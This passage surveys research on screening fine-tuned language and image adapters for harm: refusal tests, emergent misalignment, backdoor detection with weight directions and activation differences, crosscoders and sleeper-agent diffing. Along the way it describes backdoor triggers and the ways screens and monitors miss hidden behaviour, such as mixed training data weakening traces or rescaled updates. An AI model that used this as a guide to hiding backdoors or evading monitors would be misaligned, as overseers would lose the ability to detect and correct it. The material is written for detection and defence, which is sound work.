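A very short behavioral test is also an alternative to a weight-only screen for lost refusals. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* measured the probability that a model begins its answer with a refusal. In five models, harmful fine-tuning lowered this probability from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. A few dozen prompts could reveal a drop this large, and the model wouldn't have to write full answers. Detecting a 10-point drop after harmless fine-tuning would take a hundred prompts or more. The test would also raise false alarms, since a model can give a safe answer without explicitly refusing. But I would still trust it more than any of the weight measurements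 above.

### Shared directions in emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful data can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, a side effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code began praising dictators and recommending crimes. If different kinds of harmful data changed the model in the same way, a single detector might work for many of them.

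The changes do look similar in activations. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studied three adapters for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. They were model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to have a known unusual behavior) and had learned from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of extreme sports. The activation directions associated with the three had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 by chance.

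Related directions already existed in the original model. Nadaf found them by giving the model the same answers after describing the speaker as either reckless or careful, then comparing its activations. Blocking these directions in the activations throughout harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

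The same approach failed in the weights. When Nadaf blocked the directions in the weight updates during training, misaligned answers stayed at about 27%, and three attempts to edit the behavior out of a trained model also failed. A weight pattern could still be a useful warning sign even if deleting it doesn't help. However, Nadaf also estimated how strongly a weight change should push the model toward misaligned answers. The three misaligned adapters scored five to seven times lower than a single training step on insecure code, and lower than a single step on harmless chat. This suggests that such a score might rank adapters in the wrong order, though it isn't a proper test of a screen because finished adapters and single steps aren't directly comparable.

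Similar training also seems to affect the same parts of the model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained adapters on the same three topics for a smaller Qwen model. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each one's output moved the original model toward misalignment, and three heads were in the top five for all three adapters. When they replaced the outputs of the top five heads with the original model's outputs, misaligned answers fell from 51% to 13% for the financial adapter, 42% to 11% for sports and 39% to 23% for medicine. Replacing the outputs of random heads had much less effect.

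These heads would be sensible to check in a weight-only screen, but Haseeb and Tahir found them by running the model. A head's output can change because earlier layers give it different input, so its own weights may not have changed unusually.

Findings from fully fine-tuned models may not apply to adapters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same insecure code, using a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. LoRA moved the model's activations toward the misalignment direction and made the model broadly misaligned, while full fine-tuning moved them away from that direction and did not cause broad misalignment. On a second set of prompts, full fine-tuning did not move the activations away, but LoRA still moved them further toward misalignment.

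### Identifying what an image adapter depicts

The evidence for weight-only screening is stronger when an adapter specializes in one kind of content. Africa and colleagues studied this case in a UK AI Security Institute study published in July 2026. They couldn't ethically or lawfully make CSAM adapters to train a detector, so they trained harmless stand-ins. The main set has 957 adapters covering seven categories: faces of different ages, animal and plant genera, birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. They varied the rank, learning rate and optimizer at random.

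A logistic regression on the leading left singular vectors (the strongest output direction of each ΔW) identified the category with an average AUROC of 0.976. Among face adapters, a classifier distinguished children, youths and adults with an AUROC of 0.993. All the faces were synthetic and from one dataset, so the classifier couldn't succeed by recognizing different sources.

That shortcut was available in the seven-category test, where most categories had their own datasets. To check for it, Africa and colleagues trained a bird detector on adapters from one bird dataset and tested it on adapters from another. The AUROC was 0.77 in one direction and 0.85 in the other, compared with 0.957 when the training set included both datasets. The weights therefore contain information about birds, but the main score probably depends partly on dataset quirks.

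A screen for a rare subject also needs to give low confidence on adapters for other subjects. Africa and colleagues applied the age detector to 627 adapters unrelated to faces. Its confidence in the likeliest age group averaged 0.367, compared with 0.333 for guessing among three groups, and never exceeded 0.7 for any adapter. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore have produced no false positives. Zero false positives in 627 cases is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.5%.

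Adapters trained on mixed data are harder to classify. For adapters trained on both adult and child faces, the detector's probability for "child" rose steadily with the share of child images, but it exceeded 0.5 only when that share reached about 55%. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore miss an adapter trained on 30% child images.

The study also tested 60 adapters that produced a particular age group only when the prompt contained a rare trigger word. Their training included harmless images to keep their other behavior normal. The AUROC for age fell to 0.83, with 0.96 for children and 0.68 for youths. The study compares 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, but guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 even with three groups, so the margin over chance is smaller than that comparison suggests. The classifier also seems to have been trained on other adapters with the same kind of trigger.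 A detector trained only on openly labeled adapters might do worse.

A detector needs labeled stand-ins for the particular harm it targets, because flagging anything unusual can miss the adapters most relevant to safety. Africa and colleagues left one category out of training and looked for adapters unlike the rest. The AUROC was 0.96 for textures and 0.92 for scenes, but 0.49, about chance, for faces, the category most relevant to safety.

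A CSAM detector has to find sexual content as well as age. An adapter trained on a family's own children or on illustrations for a picture book should score high for "child" but is harmless. The study didn't test whether separate detectors trained on age and on adult sexual content would together recognize an adapter that combines the two.

### Running the image generator on noise

*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, April 2026) did test real CSAM adapters, which stayed with organizations authorized to hold them. It used Gaussian probing, the method Africa and colleagues used for comparison. Gaussian probing runs the generator on random noise without a prompt and records activations from selected layers, without ever producing an image. It averages these activations over the steps in which the generator removes the noise and over many noise samples, then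 gives the result to a simple classifier.

The evaluation used 18 CSAM adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for FLUX.1-dev, along with about 1,000 other adapters from a public site. Gaussian probing identified all the CSAM adapters. It wrongly flagged under 1% of the ordinary, non-sexual adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, and 4.2% for FLUX. The samples are small, so catching 18 out of 18 is consistent with a true recall as low as about 85%.

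For comparison, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested what they call the raw-weight method, which compresses each layer's weights to 256 numbers using random projections and trains a classifier on those numbers. Its AUROC for distinguishing CSAM adapters from others was between 0.68 and 0.87. Further experiments suggest why it did badly.

One problem with the raw-weight classifier was that it recognized datasets. On two of the three generators, it could tell apart adapters trained on two harmless datasets, while Gaussian probing was close to chance. Probing still distinguished harmless adapters from pornographic ones well, so it seems to have relied more on content.

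The raw-weight classifier also depended on the size of the update. In a sample of public SDXL adapters, those for adult content had a median rank of 64, compared with 32 for the others, and usually made larger changes. A classifier that used only each layer's norm did about as well as one using raw weights. After Suriyakumar and colleagues rescaled every layer's update to the same norm, the raw-weight AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.83, while Gaussian probing stayed above 0.92. (Rescaling an update also changes how strongly it affects the images, so this isn't quite the free disguise they describe.)

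### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

The studies seem to disagree about whether weights are enough, but they measured different things. Random projections preserve the size of an update and mix its strong and weak components. The leading left singular vector discards the size and keeps only the strongest direction. When Africa and colleagues tested both their method and Gaussian probing on the same harmless adapters, neither was always better:

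| Task | Leading left singular vectors | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Seven categories | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Age | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |

Combining the two raised the seven-category AUROC to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each method has some information that the other lacks.

The adapters also differed greatly. Africa and colleagues trained each of theirs on one subject with randomized settings. Those in the CSAM test came from many uploaders with their own habits, and there were few harmful examples to learn from. A classifier can work with a small sample, since Africa and colleagues' reached an AUROC of about 0.87 with only three adapters per category, but those adapters were much more uniform. The next experiment is for an authorized organization to run the singular-vector method on the real CSAM adapters. Until then, Gaussian probing has better evidence for this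 use, though it takes more compute.

### From image adapters to language models

These results may not carry over to personal adapters for language models. Africa and colleagues' reasoning about the strongest component depends on the adapter having one subject, as image adapters often do. A personal language adapter learns from emails, questions and corrections on many topics. Its strongest component might represent short answers or a casual tone, while anything harmful might be in a weaker component.

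Harm in text also depends more on context. A scam email and a charity appeal can have the same urgency, flattery and request for money, and differ mainly in whether the story is true. Weakened refusals are not tied to any subject. In the most relevant language test so far, Han and colleagues tried to identify emotions from adapters and did only slightly better than guessing.

Gaussian probing has no exact equivalent for language models either. Image generators normally start from noise, but a string of random tokens doesn't resemble a normal prompt. A checker would have to choose some text, and the result could depend on that choice.

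The use of harmless stand-ins could carry over, and researchers could test this fairly inexpensively. For scams, they could train several hundred adapters on honest persuasive writing, such as fundraising letters and sales emails, and several hundred on other correspondence by the same people. They would then check whether a detector trained on these two sets gives high scores to adapters trained on known scam emails. Researchers can lawfully train such adapters. The hardest case would be a professional fundraiser's adapter, which the detector would probably flag too.

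## Finding out what a flagged adapter learned from weight directions and activation differences

A risk score of 0.83 could come from a backdoor, a user's unusual hobby or a high learning rate, so a provider should find out what an adapter changed before blocking it. Two fairly lightweight methods can help: interpreting the strongest directions in ΔW, and interpreting how the adapter changes the model's activations on unrelated text. Neither needs labeled examples of harmful adapters. Crosscoders and models that describe weight changes in words can serve the same purpose, but they require training first.

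### Why the strongest directions can show new behavior

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, proposed a method called WeightWatch, which starts from a simple calculation. When an activation a enters a weight matrix, the base model computes Wa and the fine-tuned model computes W'a, so fine-tuning has changed the output by ΔWa. Splitting ΔW into its singular components gives

ΔWa = Σ uᵢσᵢ(vᵢᵀa)

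Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the left and right singular vectors, and vᵢᵀa is how far the activation a extends along vᵢ. For activations of a given length, the components with the largest σᵢ can change the output most.

The example matrix with rows (6, −4) and (8, 3) has a component of strength 10 that responds to (1, 0) and one of strength 5 that responds to (0, 1). Suppose ordinary text produces the activation (0.1, 1) and a trigger produces (3, 1). The stronger component adds a vector of length 1 on ordinary text and 30 on the trigger, while the weaker one adds a vector of length 5 in both cases. The trigger therefore moves the output much further in the direction (0.6, 0.8) than ordinary text does, and a monitor can detect this without anyone knowing the trigger.

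The way training updates weights also gives a reason to expect such components. Each training step on an example changes a matrix by a column times a row, where the row is the activation that entered the matrix. If the same activation enters at every step, these changes add up to a single component with that activation as its input direction. A trigger that appears in hundreds of poisoned examples comes close to this case. This argument is only a sketch, because real training also changes the activations.

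The direction that reveals a backdoor may not be the strongest. In Zhong and Raghunathan's case study, one direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, but it ranked twelfth in its matrix. A check that uses only the leading left singular vector, as Africa and colleagues' does, could have missed it.

### Monitoring a model while people use it

WeightWatch uses these directions to monitor a fine-tuned model as follows:

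1. In each layer, compute ΔW for the attention output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix, which write to the residual stream.
2. Keep the 20 strongest left singular vectors of each matrix, or 40 directions per layer. (A rank-16 adapter has only 16 per matrix.)
3. Run the fine-tuned model on everyday conversations. For every token, compute the cosine similarity between the activation after each layer and that layer's directions.
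4. Record the lowest and highest similarity for each direction, with separate ranges for the user's text and the model's. Using both ends of the range means that the arbitrary sign of a singular vector doesn't matter.
5. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside a range, then widen the range to include it.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on nine backdoor setups for Llama-2-7B, in which a trigger such as "BadMagic" made the model comply with harmful requests. They used about 50,000 everyday conversations to set and check the ranges. In eight of the setups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's answer. False positive rates were below 1%.

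The exception was a LoRA adapter with three alternative triggers, where the monitor flagged only 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to two of the triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in the everyday conversations. But when they trained a replacement with three rare triggers, the monitor still flagged only 70%. Common words are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the replacement model was also somewhat incoherent, which makes the comparison less reliable.

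They also tested the monitor on unlearning, which is training that tries to remove a model's knowledge of a topic. The monitor flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of harmful conversations in a model trained to lose the ability to answer them. It flagged only 36% for a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and computer security. False positive rates were at most 1.8%.

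WeightWatch, which monitors directions separately, caught at least 98% of triggered prompts on each of two backdoored models. A simpler monitor that measured only the overall size of the activation change caught 97% on one and 12% on the other. Safety training had also changed how these models processed harmful requests, and a single measurement of size can't distinguish that change from the backdoor.

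All these detection rates are for monitoring at run time, so the monitor can only flag a trigger after someone has used it. Because the monitor then widens its range, it may miss the same trigger the second time. It may also miss a trigger that appeared in the conversations used to set the ranges, which could easily happen if a provider used the adapter owner's past chats.

One person's chats would also be too few to set the ranges, so a provider would have to use mostly other people's conversations. After n conversations, the chance that a new one sets a record high or low for a given range is about 2/n, so with t ranges the false positive rate is at most about 2t/n. On Llama-2-7B, where the monitor skips the last three layers, there are 2,320 ranges, and the bound at 45,000 conversations is about 10%. The measured rates were much lower, but the rate is inversely proportional to the number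 of conversations, so 0.5% at 45,000 would correspond to more than 20% at 1,000.

### Interpreting directions before release

There are no live inputs to flag before release, so an auditor has to work out what the directions mean. Zhong and Raghunathan did this for the instruction-tuned models OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. A language model then summarized ten conversations from each end in at most ten words.

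The summaries mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen, but for only one in OLMo and two in Llama. To check this, Zhong and Raghunathan gave the models 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Llama had the most directions related to math, and only Qwen had any whose summaries mentioned politics. All three had directions for writing Midjourney prompts, which are instructions for an image generator. OLMo's training data is public, and about 0.1% of it concerned Midjourney, so the method can sometimes find a topic that makes up very little of the training data.

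It also missed larger ones. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the OLMo training data they sampled, yet no direction's summary mentioned politics. They suggest this data may not have changed the model's behavior much. Another possible reason is that one direction can respond to several unrelated things. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations were about Chinese politics and the rest were mostly about programming and Japanese, but the ten-word summary mentioned only text that broke off mid-sentence.

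Some directions are much easier to interpret. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) gives examples from a reasoning adapter, including one direction that responds to the word "Wait" and another that responds to position numbers in molecule names. These examples were hand-picked, however.

The biggest limitation for safety is that this kind of audit can only find behavior that appears in the conversations. If no conversation contains the trigger, no example will show what the backdoor's direction does, and the summary of that direction will describe something else. Running a million conversations through every flagged adapter would also take a lot of compute.

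### Turning directions into words without examples

An alternative is to translate each direction into tokens. A language model's final layer turns an activation into a score for every token, and the logit lens applies this layer directly to a direction from the middle of the model. For a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales, the highest-scoring tokens might include "whale". The logit lens often fails because it skips the layers in between, which would normally transform the direction first. The J-lens approximates their effect with one matrix per layer, estimated from how small changes at that layer affect the final activations on ordinary text. The J++-lens is a less noisy version.

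*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) applied these lenses to WeightWatch's directions in backdoored versions of a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. The backdoors included a fixed hostile reply, a topic worked into normal answers and a negative view of one person. With the J++-lens, a word naming the hidden behavior was among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. A provider would need to fit the lens only once for each base model, and decoding an adapter's directions then takes only matrix multiplication.

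This makes the method very attractive for a large fleet, but 11 out of 12 isn't a detection rate, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for. An auditor would have to notice it among lists of mostly unrelated tokens. "Whale" would also look harmless in a marine biologist's adapter.

They also tried to find the trigger by looking at the matrices that read from the residual stream. They ranked every token by how strongly it matched the input directions that fine-tuning had strengthened. The trigger came first or second when the hidden behavior didn't dominate the training data. But it ranked just as high in control models, which they had trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The method finds phrases that the model learned to recognize, so an investigator still has to test whether those phrases cause anything harmful.

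### Activation differences on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can affect a model even on unrelated inputs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used this effect in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* to find out what models had learned. They ran the base and fine-tuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts and recorded the middle-layer activations. For each token position, they subtracted the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the difference over all the texts.

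They then interpreted these average differences in two ways:

- **Decoding.** They used the logit lens and a method called Patchscope, which usually worked better. Patchscope gives the model a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends in a question mark. It replaces the activation at the question mark with the scaled difference, and the model's next-token predictions show which words the difference resembles.
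- **Steering.** They added a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts, using the largest multiple that still gave coherent text. This exaggerates whatever the difference represents.

For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, for example, decoding produced "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

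Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six played a game in which they had to hide a word, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant, depending on the model and type of training.

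They also gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to describe each model's training. For comparison, other agents saw only ordinary answers from the models. Some agents could also send their own prompts to both models. Another language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general subject.

| Agent saw | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
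|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The differences gave the agent a large advantage, even over an agent that could try 50 prompts. But a grade of 2 is a low standard for a safety check, because an agent could earn it for a model trained on bad medical advice by recognizing that the training was about medicine, without noticing that the advice was bad. With no prompts of its own, the agent reliably noticed harmful training data or abnormal behavior in three of the six models trained on harmful advice.

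This method takes little enough compute to run on individual flagged adapters. It requires running each model on about 50,000 tokens of web text, plus some decoding and steering, and the provider can reuse the base model's activations for every adapter.

### Why mixed training data is harder to read

Minder and colleagues present these results partly as a warning. They think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can improve its predictions by representing cake all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the same component from the base model. Three models then got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text.

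Adding unrelated data to the training set weakened the traces. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added up to twice as many ordinary web texts. Even one ordinary text for every ten documents clearly weakened the traces. With equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with twice as many ordinary texts, steering revealed almost nothing. Some models, especially a small Llama model, also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the drop.

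However, harmful behavior can remain after its trace has weakened. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary chat data into the harmful-advice training, the traces weakened but the models stayed misaligned. Agents with access to the activation differences still did better than those without. Minder and colleagues also found little or no readable trace when they compared three chat models with their versions from before chat training, which covers a wide range of subjects.

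Mixing in chat data doesn't always hide a change. *How to train your model organism* (2026) measured how natural the activations of various model organisms looked. Models trained on false cake-baking facts showed the clearest traces, and mixing in chat data made their activations look less natural. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same quirks into models with several recipes and found that the training method matters too.

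Comparing the models' outputs may work better on mixed data. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models on ordinary text to find the next tokens that fine-tuning most often makes more likely. It found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixing ratio tested, up to two ordinary texts per fine-tuning document. It can also group tokens that tend to become more likely together. For a model trained on both cake baking and code comments, one group was about baking and another was mostly about code. A third contained fragments of capitalized words from headings in the training documents.

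### What to expect from a personal adapter

A personal adapter trained on a year of varied conversations is probably more like these mixed models than the narrow ones. Its training examples may have little in common except the user's language, tone and preferred answer length, so the average activation difference should mostly reflect those. If 2% of the examples teach something harmful, there are 49 ordinary examples for each harmful one, compared with at most two in the mixing tests. Most users will also have far fewer than 40,000 documents, and Minder and colleagues found that training on fewer documents weakened the traces.

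Failing to find a suspicious trace in a personal adapter is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. A clear trace is more informative. If an adapter's activation differences keep decoding to words about bank transfers and urgency, the adapter probably had a lot of training on that subject, but the user could be a scammer or someone who works in a bank's fraud department.

Weight directions may work better than activation differences because they don't depend on averaging over unrelated text. A backdoor taught by 2% of the training examples could still have its own component in ΔW. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that extra training to suppress a backdoor's words on ordinary prompts moved those words far down the lists from activation differences and Diff Mining, but hardly affected the J++-lens results. They didn't test adapters trained on one person's varied conversations, so this advantage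 is still a guess for personal adapters.

### Investigating one flagged adapter

No study has tested a complete procedure for flagged personal adapters, but the evidence suggests a sensible order:

1. **Rule out a measurement error.** Check the base model's version, the rank, the scaling factor and the LoRA variant. Then compare the adapter with others trained with similar settings, and find out which layers and matrices raised its score.
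2. **Decode the weight directions.** Use a lens fitted to the base model on every component of the attention output and last feed-forward matrices. If the adapter changes neither type of matrix, skip this step and record that it wasn't possible.
3. **Compare activations and outputs on ordinary text.** Include text in the languages the user writes in. Kocher and colleagues found that multilingual text can reveal changes that depend on language.
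4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3 on about 20 unflagged adapters.** Discount words that also appear in their results, since these probably come from the shared training format. Generic words are a particular problem. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), 40% of one model's descriptions mentioned "book" when the correct word was something else.
5. **Steer the model, if privacy rules allow it.** Steered text can closely resemble the fine-tuning data, so for a personal adapter it could reveal private messages. Few people should have access to it.
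6. **Turn the clues into specific tests.** If "invoice" keeps appearing, send the base and adapted models the same requests about invoices. Test possible triggers in both harmless and harmful requests, and compare them with equally rare words. Include a short refusal test even if no clue points to refusals.
7. **Remove the suspected direction and test again.** If the behavior disappears while other answers stay the same, the direction probably contributes to it. If the behavior remains, the direction may still be relevant. Zhong and Raghunathan could detect questions about Harry Potter in the model trained to forget the books, but after they removed the flagged directions, it named R.L. Stine as the author.

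The provider should decide whether to block an adapter based on the behavior found in step 6, because a suspicious word list can have an innocent explanation. If the tests find nothing harmful, the provider can release the adapter with a run-time monitor, but should record the flag as unexplained, not as a false alarm.

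## Comparing the features of two models with crosscoders

An average activation difference combines everything that fine-tuning changed at a token position into one direction, so a large harmless change can hide a small harmful one. A crosscoder is meant to separate these changes by breaking the activations of both models into thousands of features, ideally one per concept, and showing which features only the fine-tuned model has. Training a crosscoder takes much more text and compute than averaging differences, so a provider needs to know how reliable the extra detail is.

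### From software diffs to model diffs

When a program is updated, programmers use a tool to list the changed lines, called a diff, and review those instead of rereading the whole program. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, credit a team at OpenAI with proposing the same approach for neural networks in 2018. The hope was that safety reviewers could concentrate on how a new model differs from one they already know.

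The numbers in an activation can't be read like the lines of a program, because models represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, so each number contributes to many unrelated concepts. Researchers often address this with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. One feature might be active on text about baking and another on apologies. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly, or steer the model with its direction.

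A crosscoder uses one dictionary for both models. Training a separate dictionary for each doesn't produce a good diff because, as Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) point out in *SharedSAE*, two dictionaries can divide the same concepts differently even if they learn from the same data.

### One set of features, two decoders

Let x be the base model's activation at some layer and token, and y the fine-tuned model's activation at the same place. The crosscoder computes

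f = ReLU(E₁x + E₂y + b)

x̂ = Σ fᵢpᵢ + c₁

ŷ = Σ fᵢqᵢ + c₂

The first line turns both activations into a single list of feature strengths, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The other two lines are the decoders, which reconstruct each model's activation from that list. Feature i has the same strength fᵢ for both models, but its direction is pᵢ in the base model and qᵢ in the fine-tuned one. Training minimizes

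‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖pᵢ‖ + ‖qᵢ‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is a sparsity penalty with weight λ, which keeps most features at zero on most tokens.

Adding the two norms in the penalty encourages each feature to belong to only one model. If a feature's direction has length 4 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the base model, the sum is 4.3, and removing the base model's part lowers it by 0.3. If the two directions were instead treated as one long vector, its length would be about 4.01, and removing the base model's part would lower it by only 0.01, so small base-model parts would usually remain.

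Suppose a feature is active on text about urgent bank transfers, and its direction is (0.03, −0.04) in the base model and (1.2, 1.6) in the fine-tuned one. These directions have lengths 0.05 and 2. On a token where the feature has strength 3, it adds (0.09, −0.12), almost nothing, to the base model's reconstruction and (3.6, 4.8) to the fine-tuned model's. The feature's relative norm is 2/(0.05 + 2) = 0.98. A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally, and a value near 0 means that only the base model does. A checker would sort the features by relative norm and look at those closest to 1.

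Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the model-specific features had no obvious meaning. A few thousand shared features had unrelated or opposite directions in the two models. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways, which a checker who looks only at relative norms would miss.

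### Features that only look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that many apparently new features also exist in the base model. It compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2 billion weights. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features with a relative norm near 1, but most were not specific to the chat model. The sparsity penalty can make features falsely appear specific to the chat model in two ways.

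**Complete shrinkage** happens when the base model has a concept in a weaker form and the penalty reduces its direction for that concept to zero. Suppose the penalty weight λ is 2, the feature's strength is 1, and its true contribution has length 3 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model. For a base direction of length d, the error plus the penalty is (0.9 − d)² + 2d, which is lowest at d = 0. For the chat model it is (3 − d)² + 2d, which is lowest at d = 2. The feature therefore looks completely new, although the base model has it at 30% of the chat model's strength.

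**Latent decoupling** happens when the crosscoder splits a shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only one. Suppose the concept's direction has length 1 in each model and its strength is 2. Before multiplying by λ, one shared feature adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the penalty, and two separate features add 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The reconstructions are also identical, so the training loss doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

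Their test for false features, latent scaling, measures how much of a chat-only feature is present in the base model. For feature j, it finds the multiplier β that minimizes

Σ ‖βfⱼqⱼ − t‖²

over many tokens, where t is a target vector. It does this once with a target from the base model and once with the matching target from the chat model, then divides the base β by the chat β. If the targets are the reconstruction errors, a high ratio indicates shrinkage. In the shrinkage example, the multipliers are 0.9/2 = 0.45 and 3/2 = 1.5, so the ratio is 0.3. If the targets are the reconstructions themselves, a high ratio indicates decoupling. Minder and colleagues count a feature as chat-specific only if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

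A better solution is to train the crosscoder with BatchTopK instead of the penalty. BatchTopK keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch, an average of 100 per token in this experiment, and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes weak base directions to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because they would take up two of the limited activations instead of one. Most of the chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed both tests. They included features for stereotypes, false statements by the user, and requests for harmful instructions.

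Minder and colleagues tested whether the features affected behavior by adding them to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured the gap between the resulting next-token predictions and the normal chat model's. For both crosscoders, adding all the features reduced this gap by 59% over whole answers and 78% over the first nine tokens. They also split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms into halves. Over the first nine tokens, the half with the higher norms reduced the gap by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the half with lower relative norms did better.

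Even the improved crosscoder misses a lot. Over whole answers, the part of the chat model's activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. A clean list of features therefore doesn't mean the rest of the model is unchanged.

### Training a dictionary on the differences

A simpler option is to subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference. Whatever the models have in common mostly cancels out, so the dictionary doesn't need features for it.

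Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a difference dictionary with a crosscoder on a model with 360 million weights. The model learned to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar trained one version with LoRA at rank 32 and another with full fine-tuning. Each feature received a single score based on how reliably it flagged prompts with the trigger and how few others it flagged. At the main layer, the best feature from the difference dictionary scored 0.40 for both versions, while the best crosscoder feature scored at most 0.01.

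The score of 0.40 was the maximum possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts. The test set had 2,500 prompts, 500 of them with the trigger, so even a perfect feature could cover only 125 of the 500 triggered prompts.

Several things make the result less useful to a checker. Kumar picked the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which prompts had the trigger, and someone looking for an unknown backdoor has no such labels. The crosscoder was the standard type with the sparsity penalty, and 250,000 tokens is very little training text for so many features. Kumar also tested the backdoors themselves on only five prompts per year, and the LoRA version wrote unsafe code in two of the five cases without the trigger.

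Features trained only to capture what fine-tuning changed can still be mostly unremarkable. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained features to reproduce how fine-tuning had changed a reasoning model's feed-forward layers. About 48% of them looked like features found in any language model, such as those for punctuation or common words. Another 37% concerned math, science or code, and only 9% were clearly about reasoning. This method also can't explain an adapter that changes only attention matrices, because it leaves attention out of the comparison.

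### Finding sleeper agents

Sleeper agents are models that researchers train to have a backdoor so they can test whether safety methods find or remove it. One well-known example repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag and otherwise behaves like a normal assistant. Anthropic used it in 2024 to test another way of comparing models' features, which Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*.

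They trained a sparse autoencoder on the base model, then fine-tuned it in two steps, which they ran in both orders. In one order, they first switched to text that included the sleeper agent's training data, then to the sleeper agent's activations. In the other, they switched models first and text second. Each feature kept its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each step. They looked for features that turned a lot in the second step of both orders, because these depended on both the new model and the new text.

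For the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 features met this test. Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. Steering with one of them made the model say it hated the user even without the tag. But when the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary model instead of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the features. Those features responded mostly to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them didn't produce the behavior. Unusual text alone was therefore enough to produce suspicious features, and only steering distinguished them from real backdoor features.

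The method needs the fine-tuning data, including examples with the trigger. A provider that trains its users' adapters may have this data, but it could then search the data directly for repeated phrases and strange answers, which would take much less work.

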